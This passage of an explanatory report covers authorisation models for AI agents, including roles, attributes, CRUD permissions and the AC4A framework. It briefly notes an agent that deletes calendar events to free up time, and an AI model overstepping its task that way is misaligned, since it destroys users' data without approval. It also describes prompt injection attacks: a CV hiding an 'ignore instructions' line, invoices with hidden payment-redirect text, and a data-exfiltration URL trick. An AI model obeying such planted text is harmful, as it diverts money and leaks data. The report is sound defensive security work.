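# Authorisation models for autonomous software agents: roles, operation types, purposes and effects

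## What an authorisation decision is, and what changes when an agent makes the request

An authorisation model is the rule by which a computer system decides whether a requested action may go ahead. Every shared system has one. A file server applies its rule when someone opens a document, and a bank applies one when a clerk debits an account. For most of the history of computing, requests came from people or from programs whose behaviour a programmer had written in advance. Since about 2023 they have also come from autonomous software agents, which are programs, usually driven by a large language model, that receive a goal and choose their own sequence of actions to reach it. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that make another program read, change or send something. The system must decide whether to allow each call, and authorisation models differ mainly in which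 facts about the request they take into account.

### The parts of a decision

Authentication means verifying who someone is, for instance by asking for a password, while authorisation means granting them access to something. Saltzer and Schroeder made this distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and the field has kept it. A correct password shows that the person at the terminal is Maria from marketing, but not whether she may look at the salaries. In *Access Control*, their 1994 introduction to the subject, Sandhu and Samarati say that authentication must succeed before any access decision begins.

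Agents are more often authenticated but not authorised than other requesters are. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token, and so pass authentication, when nobody has delegated to it the authority for what it specifically requests.

A principal is a person, organisation, program or agent whose authority a system can represent and limit. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it is the unit of accountability, the name recorded in the log. A single tool call can involve several principals. Surapani and colleagues count five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any helper agents it recruits, and the service that carries out the call. A permission is a policy entry that allows one kind of operation on one resource or set of resources, and the policy is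 the full set of these entries and the rules for applying them. A grant gives an agent some of a user's own authority, with conditions and limits attached.

The enforcement point is the component that intercepts a request and lets it through only if the policy allows it. It often queries a separate decision point and acts on the answer. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a standard form for that exchange. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, context such as the time of day, and the decision point returns true or false. In one sample request, the subject is the user alice@example.com, the action is "can_read" and the resource is account 123. A request can also include further detail, such as the length of the extension when a library asks to extend a loan. The standard does not specify the policy itself, so two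 systems that follow it can decide the same request on different grounds.

### The access matrix

The trio of subject, resource and action is much older than the standard. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a grid with a row for each party that can act and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell holds the party's rights over the object, such as read and write. Lampson called the acting party a "domain", while later writers mostly call it a "subject". Let M[s, o] be the set of rights in the cell for subject s and object o. The system allows a request (s, o, r) exactly when r is in M[s, o].

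An accounts department might fill in a corner of such a matrix like this:

| | Supplier file | Payments account | Payroll file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | read, update | inquiry, debit | none |
| Payroll officer | none | inquiry | read, update |
| Auditor | read | inquiry | read |

A request to debit the payments account succeeds when the clerk makes it and fails when the auditor does. Sandhu and Samarati use the rights to inquire about, credit and debit a bank account to show that rights can be more refined than reading and writing. Someone with the debit right can change the stored balance without accessing it directly, because an application program reads the old figure, adjusts it and writes it back on their behalf.

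Real systems rarely store the whole grid, because most of its cells are empty. Some store it by column, as an access control list attached to each object, while others store it by row, as a list of capabilities that each subject holds. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and entitles its holder to use it. The choice matters for administration, because access control lists make it easy to see who can open one file but tedious to find everything one employee can open. With either method, the decision still depends on subject, object and right, and a cell containing "debit" does not specify an amount, a payee or a reason.

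Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight principles for building such systems, two of which recur throughout the rest of this report. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers he can name, but the airline may still bar him from printing the full passenger list. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A system that saves time by reusing the result of an old check may act on authority that has since changed. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses an action unless there is a positive reason to allow it.

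### What an agent changes

When a script pays invoices every Friday, its author can list every request it will make. An administrator can then grant only the permissions those requests need, and the enforcement point can check each request as it arrives. Least privilege and complete mediation are both achievable because the script's behaviour is known before it runs.

Nobody can write that list for an agent, because the user states a goal and the agent chooses the tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and any helpers, revising the plan as results come back. The set of available tools may also grow while the agent works, since the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard, lets agents discover and call tools on other servers. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes the agent as creating the set of requests that its authority has to cover, and says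 earlier models assumed that trusted code had fixed that set.

This history is slightly oversimplified, because human clerks also choose their requests as they go along, and the access matrix always had rows for humans. But training, a sense of what the job was for, and the knowledge that someone might read the logs also kept clerks within bounds, and none of these were in the matrix. Sandhu and Samarati give the last as a reason to keep audit records, since users who expect to be tracked may think twice before a violation. An agent is as free as a clerk to choose its requests, but its employer cannot count on it to show the same restraint, so the authorisation rules have to prevent more of the violations.

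Least privilege is the first principle that becomes harder to apply, because the smallest sufficient set of privileges depends on a plan that does not yet exist when the user delegates authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records and can either process them locally or send them to a hosted service. If it chooses the hosted service and receives only the permissions that plan uses, Wei and Xiong observe, the grant is still excessive, because local processing would have produced the report without disclosing anything to an outside company. An administrator who limits permissions to what the plan uses has not checked whether the agent should have chosen that plan.

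Complete mediation holds up better, because an agent's choices reach other systems through tool calls, and an enforcement point can stop each call provided none has a route around it. Surapani and colleagues therefore place the authorisation decision at the tool call. The difficulty lies in what the check examines. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers tend to conflate. Capability gating determines which tools are offered to the agent, while per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its particular values, may go ahead for a given principal at that moment. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit) and found that, by default, all three provide capability gating but none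 checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if they fail.

In a demonstration with a mocked merchant account, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The change went through because the tool was available to the agent and the account number had the right format. The audit concerns defaults, and a developer can add the missing authorisation check. Still, a company that has carefully chosen its agent's tools may believe it has made an authorisation decision when it has only decided which tools the agent can call.

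### Confused deputies and injected instructions

A program can act within its permissions at every step and still do what an outsider wants. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

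A confused deputy is a program that someone has tricked into using its authority for their own purpose. The compiler Hardy described had both its own authority and the user's, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking the access matrix would not have caught the problem, because the compiler did have the right to write to the billing file. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a capability that both named the output file and granted permission to write to it. A user without access to the billing file could not have passed a capability for it.

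When an agent uses a language model, anyone who can get text in front of it can try the trick. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, written to make the agent follow it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

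That title refers to an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as code. A language model offers no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input, including both the user's request and the candidate's CV. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection completely, and advises designers to use ordinary, deterministic safeguards to limit what the system can do.

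Mellafe Zuvic reports tests on 27 models in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's own task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60 per cent of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 19 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini did so every time. The tests ran in a sandbox, where no money could move. A better model evidently helps, but a company that leaves the decision to the model's judgement accepts whatever rate of unauthorised attempts remains.

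Wei and Xiong classify prompt injection as an attack on the inputs to authorisation, in which a document's text is mistaken for authority. That description fits best where the text the model reads also helps determine what the agent may do. Mellafe Zuvic's design separates the two. The operator keeps a list of verified payout accounts outside the model's reach, and the enforcement point checks each call against it. An injected sentence can then change the account number in the proposed call, but not the list.

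### The running example

An accounts agent is asked to pay an approved invoice of 4,800 euros to one supplier and email the receipt to a named colleague. It has tools to search documents, read records, update records, create payments and send email. If nothing unusual happens, it searches for the invoice, reads the supplier's record to find the bank details, creates the payment and sends the receipt. It does not need the update tool. An enforcement point between the agent and its tools receives every call before it takes effect.

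Five departures from the uneventful day will serve as test cases for each kind of rule.

1. Wrong payee. Text in the invoice tells the agent to change the supplier's bank details before it pays. The agent updates the record and then creates a payment of the right amount to the supplier's name, at the new account.
2. Double payment. The agent's payment request times out. The agent cannot tell whether the bank has acted on it, and repeats it.
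3. Excess disclosure. The agent emails the receipt to the right colleague and attaches the whole supplier file.
4. Unrelated access. While looking for the invoice, the agent opens payroll records, which its access to the records system technically lets it read.
5. Blocked legitimate work. The correct total turns out to be 4,830 euros, 30 more than the task stated.

Attacks similar to the wrong-payee case have been found outside the laboratory. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders posed as a cybersecurity company and as the target's own executives, and sent invoices of around 88,000 dollars, typically to financial controllers. To a human reader this was ordinary invoice fraud, but the messages also contained an instruction for email-reading agents, in white text one pixel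 high and in characters that do not display. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The list includes blocked legitimate work because a rule that refused every call would prevent all the other failures but would also stop the supplier from being paid. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred mistakes of refusal to mistakes of permission because people notice a wrongful refusal quickly. That is a good reason to refuse by default, but someone then has to deal with the refusals, which takes away some of the benefit of an agent that can work unsupervised.

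When one of these calls reaches the enforcement point, a rule can check the agent's role (accounts payable, say), the type of operation requested (creating a payment), the agent's purpose (settling this invoice) and the effect the call would have (moving 4,800 euros from the company's account to the supplier's).

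## Roles: authority by job function

Companies usually give a new accounts clerk the same permissions as other accounts clerks, rather than deciding that person's access system by system. Role-based access control (RBAC) formalises this practice. Administrators attach permissions to a role, which is a named job function, and assign people to roles. A person can then do only what their roles permit.

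Individual applications had used roles since the 1970s, each in its own way. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) set out a general version, and *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) developed it into a family of formal models. A proposal that grew out of this work became a US industry standard in 2004, according to NIST, the American standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked.

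### The formal model

Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's three rules, a subject can carry out a transaction only if it has an active role, an administrator has authorised it to take on that role, and the role includes that transaction. They define a transaction as a program bound to particular data, so "read savings file" counts as one but "read" does not. A bank teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs, which write different entries to the log. An administrator can therefore give them different permissions by controlling transactions, but not by controlling only read and write access.

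The base model of Sandhu and colleagues has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment, contains (u, r) when user u holds role r.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment, contains (p, r) when role r carries permission p.

Both relations are many-to-many. In a session s, one user, user(s), activates some or all of the roles they hold, so roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}. The permissions in force are those of the active roles taken together:

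perms(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s)}

The system allows a request that needs permission p exactly when p is in perms(s). Suppose a finance manager holds two roles from the access matrix in the previous section, accounts clerk and payroll officer. If she activates only the clerk role while she deals with suppliers, a request to open the payroll file fails. The base model lets her choose which of her roles are active, so she could activate the payroll role at any time.

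A role hierarchy is a partial order on R. If r ≥ q, then r inherits all the permissions of q, so a company can place "accounts manager" above "accounts clerk" without listing the clerk's permissions again. Franqueira and Wieringa (2012), in *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect*, point out that organisation charts can make poor hierarchies. A project manager ranks above a programmer and so inherits the programmer's permission to deploy code, but may lack the skill to do it. The 1996 model addresses this with private roles, which hold permissions that should not pass upwards.

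Separation of duty means that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. In the usual example, one person initiates a payment and another authorises it. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static form as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from rs. With rs = {payment initiator, payment authoriser} and n = 2, nobody can hold both roles. The dynamic form applies the same kind of pair to the roles a user activates in one session, so an employee may hold both roles but not activate both in the same session.

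In 1992 Ferraiolo and Kuhn had used "dynamic" for a different rule, under which the same person could initiate some payments and authorise others, but never authorise a payment they had initiated. The session rule alone does not guarantee this, because an employee could initiate a payment, end the session, start another as authoriser and approve it. To enforce the 1992 rule, the system has to record who initiated each payment, so its decisions depend on more than roles.

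### Why roles spread, and how they multiply

If a company has 300 staff who each need 40 permissions, administrators who assign permissions directly must maintain 300 × 40 = 12,000 entries. If the staff fall into ten jobs, each with its own role, the administrators maintain 300 entries that assign people to roles and 10 × 40 = 400 that assign permissions to roles, or 700 in total. A new recruit needs one entry instead of 40. When a job that thirty people do requires another permission, the administrator makes one change instead of thirty.

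The saving depends on jobs changing less often than the people who hold them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered a role-based policy "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover. Franqueira and Wieringa quote a projection from an economic analysis that just over half of users at organisations with more than 500 employees would have at least some permissions managed through roles in 2010.

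Exceptions require extra roles, which reduces the saving. Franqueira and Wieringa give typical examples. Tellers on probation need fewer permissions than other tellers, tellers in one location need different permissions from tellers in another, and doctors should open only their own patients' files, which in a pure role model means one role per doctor. If each of the ten jobs above needs a separate role for each combination of four locations and probation status, the company has 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 roles and 3,200 permission entries. If every employee ends up with a personal role, it has 300 × 40 + 300 = 12,300 entries, more than it had without roles.

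Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, say that conditions such as the time of day can push a large organisation into thousands of separate roles. Practitioners call this role explosion. Agents make it worse because each task needs different permissions. A role that fitted the running example exactly would permit one payment of 4,800 euros to one supplier and one email to one colleague, and would be useless the next day.

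### Three ways to give an agent a role

Sandhu and colleagues noted in 1996 that a "user" could be an intelligent autonomous agent, but for simplicity they assumed a human being. Companies that deploy agents have to decide how much authority to give them. An agent can inherit the roles of the person making the request, hold a role of its own, or get only the access common to both. ServiceNow, which sells company workflow software, offers all three options in one product, as described in its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026).

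In the running example, suppose the finance manager makes the request. She holds the clerk and payroll roles and can also search documents and send email. The company has defined a narrower role for the agent, "invoice payer", which permits it to search documents, read the supplier file, debit the payments account and send email.

An agent that inherits the manager's roles can do everything the task needs. It can also change the supplier's bank details and open the payroll file, because she can. Inheritance does guarantee that the agent can't do anything for a user that the user couldn't do themselves. If an auditor asked it to pay the invoice, the payment would fail, since auditors cannot debit the account. But an injected instruction can reach more when the user is more senior. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) lists privilege escalation and accidental data exposure as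 the risks of letting agents inherit every role.

An agent with only the invoice-payer role cannot change bank details or open payroll, whoever is asking. But if the auditor can start the agent, they can use its authority to pay an invoice they have no right to pay, much as the user of Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. ServiceNow lets administrators restrict who can start an agent, but that restriction does not limit what the agent does once it is running. Some agents still need their own role because they work when no user is present. The cloud-repair agent in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* holds its own roles on particular groups of resources and uses the user's authority as a fallback.

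The intersection deals with both problems. If U is the user's set of permissions and A is the set attached to the agent's role, the agent gets U ∩ A. It cannot open payroll for the manager, because payroll is not in A, and it cannot pay the invoice for the auditor, because the debit permission is not in U. ServiceNow calls its version role masking and can apply a mask to the workflow, then to the agent and then to certain tools. If every level uses a mask, the agent's authority can narrow from one level to the next but cannot widen.

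However, ServiceNow's masks select whole roles. If "accounts clerk" appears on both the manager's list and the agent's, the agent gets the whole role, including permission to update supplier records. The intersection can also give the agent too little access. An agent that tells staff whether a purchase fits the budget may need to read accounts that those staff cannot open. Still, for an agent that pays invoices on request, the intersection is the safest default of the three.

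Separation of duty is harder to preserve, whichever option a company picks. Sandhu and colleagues warn that it breaks down when one person has two user identifiers. An employee who initiates payments and also directs an agent with the authoriser role is in much the same position. Using two separate agents may not solve the problem. Separation of duty relies on collusion being difficult, and Ferraiolo and colleagues describe organisations that divide a task among people with different skills or divergent interests. Two agents that run on the same language model and read the same doctored invoice could make the same mistake without colluding.

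### The premise behind a role

A clerk has permission to update bank details because suppliers sometimes change banks. The role grants this permission but doesn't specify when to use it. RBAC therefore assumes that whoever holds a role will use it as the job requires, although its definitions don't state this.

This assumption was tolerable for employees, because training and audit logs restrain them and a clerk who diverts a payment can lose their job or go to prison. Fixed programs met it for a different reason. Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected someone to certify each transaction before relying on it, so a deposit program would do the same thing whoever ran it.

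The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, and nobody has certified the sequence of calls it is about to make. In its documentation for Entra Agent ID, a system that gives agents their own identities, Microsoft acknowledges that many of the more powerful capabilities "assume a human administrator with careful intent". It therefore bars agents from roles such as Global Administrator and User Administrator, and human administrators cannot make an exception. But an agent may still be a Billing Administrator or an Exchange Administrator, the role for managing a company's email system. Barring the most powerful roles reduces the harm an agent can do, but the remaining roles still depend on the holder acting with careful intent.

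One way to replace the premise is to return to Ferraiolo and Kuhn's idea of a transaction. A payment tool that accepts any account number and amount lets the agent choose both. A tool that accepts only the reference of an approved invoice, and looks up the payee and sum itself, leaves the agent very little to get wrong, and an engineer can test it before any agent uses it. Where a company cannot make its tools that narrow, the enforcement point has to check the details of each call against facts that the agent cannot alter.

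### What roles still do well

Agents should have roles, because an auditor can then determine the most an agent could do by listing its roles and their permissions, without predicting its plans. The limit also holds if the agent misunderstands its task or an attacker takes it over, as long as every call passes through the enforcement point. Franqueira and Wieringa count simpler auditing among the model's main strengths and mention its use in showing compliance with laws such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers corporate accounts. In practice, whether an auditor can list a role's permissions depends on the product. The 2001 proposal required systems to list each user's roles but made listing each role's permissions optional, because many well-accepted products could not do it.

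Roles can also be combined with other rules. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's third rule allows a transaction only if the role includes it, so a transaction outside the role always fails, but one inside it may still have to pass further checks. Their example is a trainee who holds the supervisor role but is denied some of its transactions. An agent's role can likewise set an outer limit, with other rules determining what is allowed within it. Some systems also use the role to check whether a requester may claim a stated purpose.

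Such a limit is easy to write. *Cedar Authorization*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, gives an example with a single rule, which permits the search tool. When a user tells the agent to search for quarterly reports and then delete record 42, the system allows the search but blocks the deletion, because it refuses every tool that no rule permits.

### Attributes and relationships

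Two later models respond to the coarseness of roles. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses a condition on the attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Where the role model needed a separate role for each location, one rule is enough:

allow(u, pay, v) if u.job = accounts payable and v.status = approved and v.site = u.site

Here u is the requester and v is the invoice. The rule works equally well for four sites or forty, and it uses the invoice's approval status, which no role contains.

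Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) decides by the links between people and things, such as ownership or membership. It suits the case of the doctors, where the right to open a file depends on whose patient it concerns. A version for the accounts department might read:

allow(u, read, f) if u handles an invoice v, supplier s issued v, and f is the file on s

An agent that handles one invoice can then open one supplier's file. It can open no other supplier's, and no payroll records.

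The extra precision can require many more rules. Kuhn and colleagues say that n attributes may require up to 2ⁿ rules, or 1,024 for ten yes-or-no attributes. Auditing is also harder, because what an agent may do now varies with the status and site of every invoice. Kuhn and colleagues favour combining roles and attributes, which fits well with using the role as an outer limit.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies attribute-based control to agents. A developer adds about ten lines of code to place a client between the agent and its tools. The client intercepts each call, sends the details to a central server and carries out the server's decision. A policy on the server can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, the values in the call, its destination address and the history of the session. The server can apply fixed rules, consult a language model or pass the call to a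 person for review.

The session history adds the most to what roles can do, because Sandhu and colleagues expressly left control over sequences of operations out of their model. An accounts department could, for instance, have AgentGuard deny any payment to a supplier whose bank details the agent changed earlier in the session. Luo and colleagues compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems, but its performance is unknown because they report no measurements of the attacks it stops, the legitimate calls it refuses or the delay it adds. The agent's side of the connection also supplies some of the attributes, including the agent's role and trust level, so a deployer must keep the code that reports them out of the language model's reach. Other designs attach attributes to the tools. SEAgent, presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026),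 labels tools as trusted or untrusted.

### Verdicts on the five cases

When the finance manager asks for the payment, roles without added attributes or relationships give these results. Intersecting her permissions with those of the invoice-payer role gives the same results as the right-hand column.

| Case | Agent inherits the manager's roles | Agent has the invoice-payer role |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | update and payment both pass | update fails |
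| Double payment | both payments pass | both payments pass |
| Excess disclosure | email passes | email passes |
| Unrelated access | payroll request passes | payroll request fails |
| Corrected total of 4,830 euros | payment passes | payment passes |

The narrow role most clearly succeeds at blocking unrelated access, but only because someone defined it around the supplier file. If the role had instead allowed the agent to "read records", the payroll request would have passed. The narrow role also stops the wrong-payee attack by blocking the change of bank details. That protection fails if the payment tool accepts an account number directly, because an attacker can then use injected text to instruct the agent to put the attacker's number in the payment call.

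The role rule doesn't prevent the double payment because each request is a debit by an agent with permission to debit, and the rule doesn't depend on earlier calls. It doesn't prevent the excess disclosure because the agent's job requires permission both to read the supplier file and to send email. The rule correctly allows the corrected invoice, but it would also allow a payment of 48,300 euros because the role doesn't limit the amount.

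## Operation types: permission to create, read, update or delete

The invoice-payer role stopped the agent from changing a supplier's bank details because the role included permission to read the supplier file but not to update it. Reading and updating are operation types, the general kinds of thing a program can do to stored data. The classic list also includes creating and deleting, and programmers have called the four CRUD since the early 1980s. A CRUD permission pairs one of these operation types with one or more resources.

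A role determines who holds a permission, while an operation type determines what the permission allows. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, defines what a role allows separately from who holds it. The sample role "secret-reader" in Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* lists three verbs, "get", "watch" and "list", that apply to secrets such as passwords and keys. A separate entry, the role binding, assigns the role to particular users, groups or programs. An administrator can therefore add "delete" to the verbs without changing who holds the role, or bind an agent to the role without changing the verbs.

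Let O be the set of resources and V = {create, read, update, delete}. A grant is a set G ⊆ O × V, and the system allows a request to perform operation v on resource o exactly when (o, v) is in G. G is one row of Lampson's access matrix, restricted to four rights. These four operations apply to almost anything a computer stores, unlike a right such as "debit", which makes sense only for an account.

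### From database commands to lists of tools

In SQL, the standard language for databases, the four operations are the commands INSERT, SELECT, UPDATE and DELETE. An administrator can let an account select rows from the supplier table and do nothing else. Web services later applied the same idea to HTTP, the protocol between browsers and servers, in which every request has a method. By convention, POST creates a resource, GET reads it, PUT replaces it, PATCH changes part of it and DELETE deletes it.

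Create, read, update and delete correspond less closely to HTTP methods than to database operations. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) defines POST as a request for a resource to process the enclosed data "according to the resource's own specific semantics". A POST request can create a record, submit a form or add a message to a bulletin board. An administrator who allows POST requests to a payments service therefore allows any operation the service performs in response.

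OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorise one application to act on their account at another, made the labels coarser still. An application asks for scopes, which are short names for kinds of access. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell write in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that scopes are sufficient for a request such as read access to someone's profile, but not for a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Wei and Xiong describe how such a system loses a user's restrictions. An instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail service then checks only that the credential is valid, so no step verifies the summary or the recipient.

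Lodderstedt et al. address this with a structured request that can state the amount, the currency, the creditor's name and the account number. If one object in the request lists several verbs and several kinds of data, it covers every combination of them. For example, an application that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects, because a single object listing "read" and "write" for "contacts" and "photos" would also give it write access to the contacts.

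Agent platforms mostly use the tool as the unit of permission. Under AWS's *policy schema constraints*, AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, treats each MCP tool as one action that a policy can permit. A list of allowed tools can grant create, read, update and delete permissions separately if each tool performs one operation on one kind of resource, as a tool named "create_payment" presumably does. If a single "manage_records" tool reads, edits and deletes, an administrator cannot use the list to allow only reading. MCP also lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only, but administrators who rely on that label must trust the supplier.

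### A matrix for the accounts agent

A CRUD matrix for the invoice task has a row for each kind of resource and a column for each verb.

| Resource | Create | Read | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | no | yes | no | no |
| Supplier records | no | yes | no | no |
| Payroll records | no | no | no | no |
| Payments | yes | yes | no | no |
| Emails | yes | no | no | no |

The finance manager can quickly check all twenty cells without knowing how the agent plans or how the payment software is built. The same four columns would also work for a calendar, a shared drive or a customer database. Because the "delete" column is empty, the agent cannot delete anything through these tools, even if it misunderstands a task or receives an injected instruction, provided every call passes through the enforcement point.

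The scheme's most useful grant is read-only access. If the manager only wanted a list of overdue invoices, she could allow only the "read" cells for invoices and payments, and the agent could not pay anyone. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find room in their calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events. With read permission alone, it could only have reported where the gaps were.

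As with roles, how precisely these permissions limit an agent depends on how finely someone has divided the resources. For example, the matrix can exclude payroll from the agent's access only because payroll has its own row.

### How well the verb predicts the harm

Whether an operation reads or changes something is a fair guide to how much damage a call could do. The distinction between create, update and delete is a much weaker guide, but an administrator who grants "create" more readily than "delete" is relying on it.

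Creating a draft note and creating a payment record require the same create permission, but only the payment record spends 4,800 euros. Updating a supplier's telephone number is minor, while updating the account number in the same record redirects every later payment that relies on it. Deletion is often less drastic than an update. Fielding defines the DELETE method as removing the link between an address and what it served, and notes that the underlying data may survive. An invoice in a recycle bin can be restored, but an update that overwrites the only copy of a figure may be final, which is why some systems classify actions by whether anyone can reverse them.

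A single request can also perform more than one type of operation. In Fielding's example, a website keeps an address for the current version of an article and separate addresses for each version. A PUT request that updates the current version may also create a new version and add links between related resources.

Reading is safer than the other operations, but a read request to an outside server also sends data to it. A web address can contain text, and *HTTP Semantics* warns that forms using GET may put sensitive data there. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to load a page on an attacker's server, with the supplier's bank details added to the end of the address. The operation is a read, but the attacker can collect the details from the server's log. Wei and Xiong also observe that a single fetch can exfiltrate data. A read-only grant for an agent with web access therefore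 needs a list of permitted servers. Even then, the matrix does not control what the agent does with data it has legitimately read.

The HTTP standard describes GET as safe only in a limited sense. Fielding (2002) explained in a mailing-list message that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET request to be safe, not its results. If a GET request loses someone money, whoever built the service is at fault. This is a sensible way to assign blame between programmers, but it is less help to a company deciding whether to let an agent make the request, because the company loses the money either way.

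Other actions do not fit naturally under any one of the four operations. A shop could record a refund as a new payment, an update to an order or the deletion of a charge. Publishing a document may mean changing one field from "draft" to "public". In Kubernetes, programs can request a certificate that proves their identity to the system, and someone approves the request by updating part of it. ARMO's security check for administrators, *Minimize access to the approval sub-resource of certificatesigningrequests objects*, warns that anyone permitted to make this update can in effect create new accounts with high privileges, and may end up in full control of the system.

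For Google's version of Kubernetes, Google Cloud's *API permissions* lists separate permissions for "approve" and "update", although both are PUT requests. Lodderstedt and colleagues likewise use "initiate", "status" and "cancel" as the actions for a payment. An administrator can learn far more from such names than from "create" or "update". But every service then has its own vocabulary for the administrator to learn, which removes much of the appeal of the four verbs.

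### AC4A: computing the permissions a call needs

AC4A, an access control framework for agents, keeps the verbs simple and specifies resources more exactly. Each application declares its resources as a tree. In a calendar's tree, years contain months and months contain days, so Year(2026)::Month(June) represents all events in that month. A question mark can replace any value. A permission pairs a resource with an action, as in (Year(2026)::Month(June), read), and permission for a month covers all its days.

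When the agent calls the calendar, AC4A intercepts the call and runs a permission function supplied by the application. This function takes the call's name and arguments and returns permissions sufficient for it. If the agent asks for events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, the function could return read permission for those 46 days, or round up to the whole of January and February. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs. If the user has granted read access only to January, February remains and AC4A refuses the call. If the user has granted read access to both months, nothing remains and the call goes ahead. AC4A makes this comparison separately for each action, so permission to create events does not allow an agent to read them.

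The application must also supply the function that does the subtraction, because AC4A treats "January" as a label with no meaning. Sharma and Grossman state that the check is sound if this function never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and let every call through. The function must also return every part of the need that no permission covers.

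Some agents operate a web browser instead of calling a service directly. For these, a configuration file links parts of a page to resources and actions, and AC4A hides any part that the agent lacks permission for before the agent receives the page. The same permissions therefore govern access to the calendar through the browser and through direct calls. Sharma and Grossman recommend requiring broad permissions for any service call that the application has not mapped, but on a web page, any element not listed in the file stays visible and needs no permission. They chose this default because pages contain thousands of elements, most of which are things like headings and logos. This default reverses the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and it lets the agent press any button that someone forgot to list.

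In the first of Sharma and Grossman's two case studies, an agent could play noughts and crosses freely but needed permission to view or delete past games. With read permission it could view them but not delete them, and after the user added write permission it could do both. In the browser version, dark boxes covered the history when the agent had no permissions and only the delete buttons when it had read permission.

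The more realistic study involved booking a flight with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The user granted read access to the calendar for June 2026, and AC4A blocked requests to read July and to add an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights once it had read access to them, but it could not book flight DL 1847 until the user granted permission to create that booking. AC4A also blocked the agent's attempt to fetch the credit card details. A browser agent met the same limits on the real Outlook and Expedia pages. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the studies show that AC4A can enforce such limits on real applications, but not how many attacks it would stop or how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

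For the accounts department, the tree could separate a supplier's contact details from its bank details. An agent could then correct a telephone number without being able to change the account number. This addresses one weakness of a plain "update" permission, but it depends on the mapping from calls to permissions, which Sharma and Grossman consider the framework's most significant practical limitation. Their sample code, for example, picks the action for a calendar call by checking the call's name for words such as "create" or "update", and treats everything else as a read. If someone added a call named "delete_event" without changing that code, an agent with read permission could use it.

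AC4A cannot compare amounts, so to allow a checkout only under 200 dollars, an application would have to declare "checkout under 200 dollars" as a separate resource type. Permissions last until the user removes them, and in the usual scheme "write" includes deletion. A user who lets an agent edit one event on Tuesday has therefore also let it delete that day's other events, whether it does so this week or next month.

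### Progent: rules on the arguments

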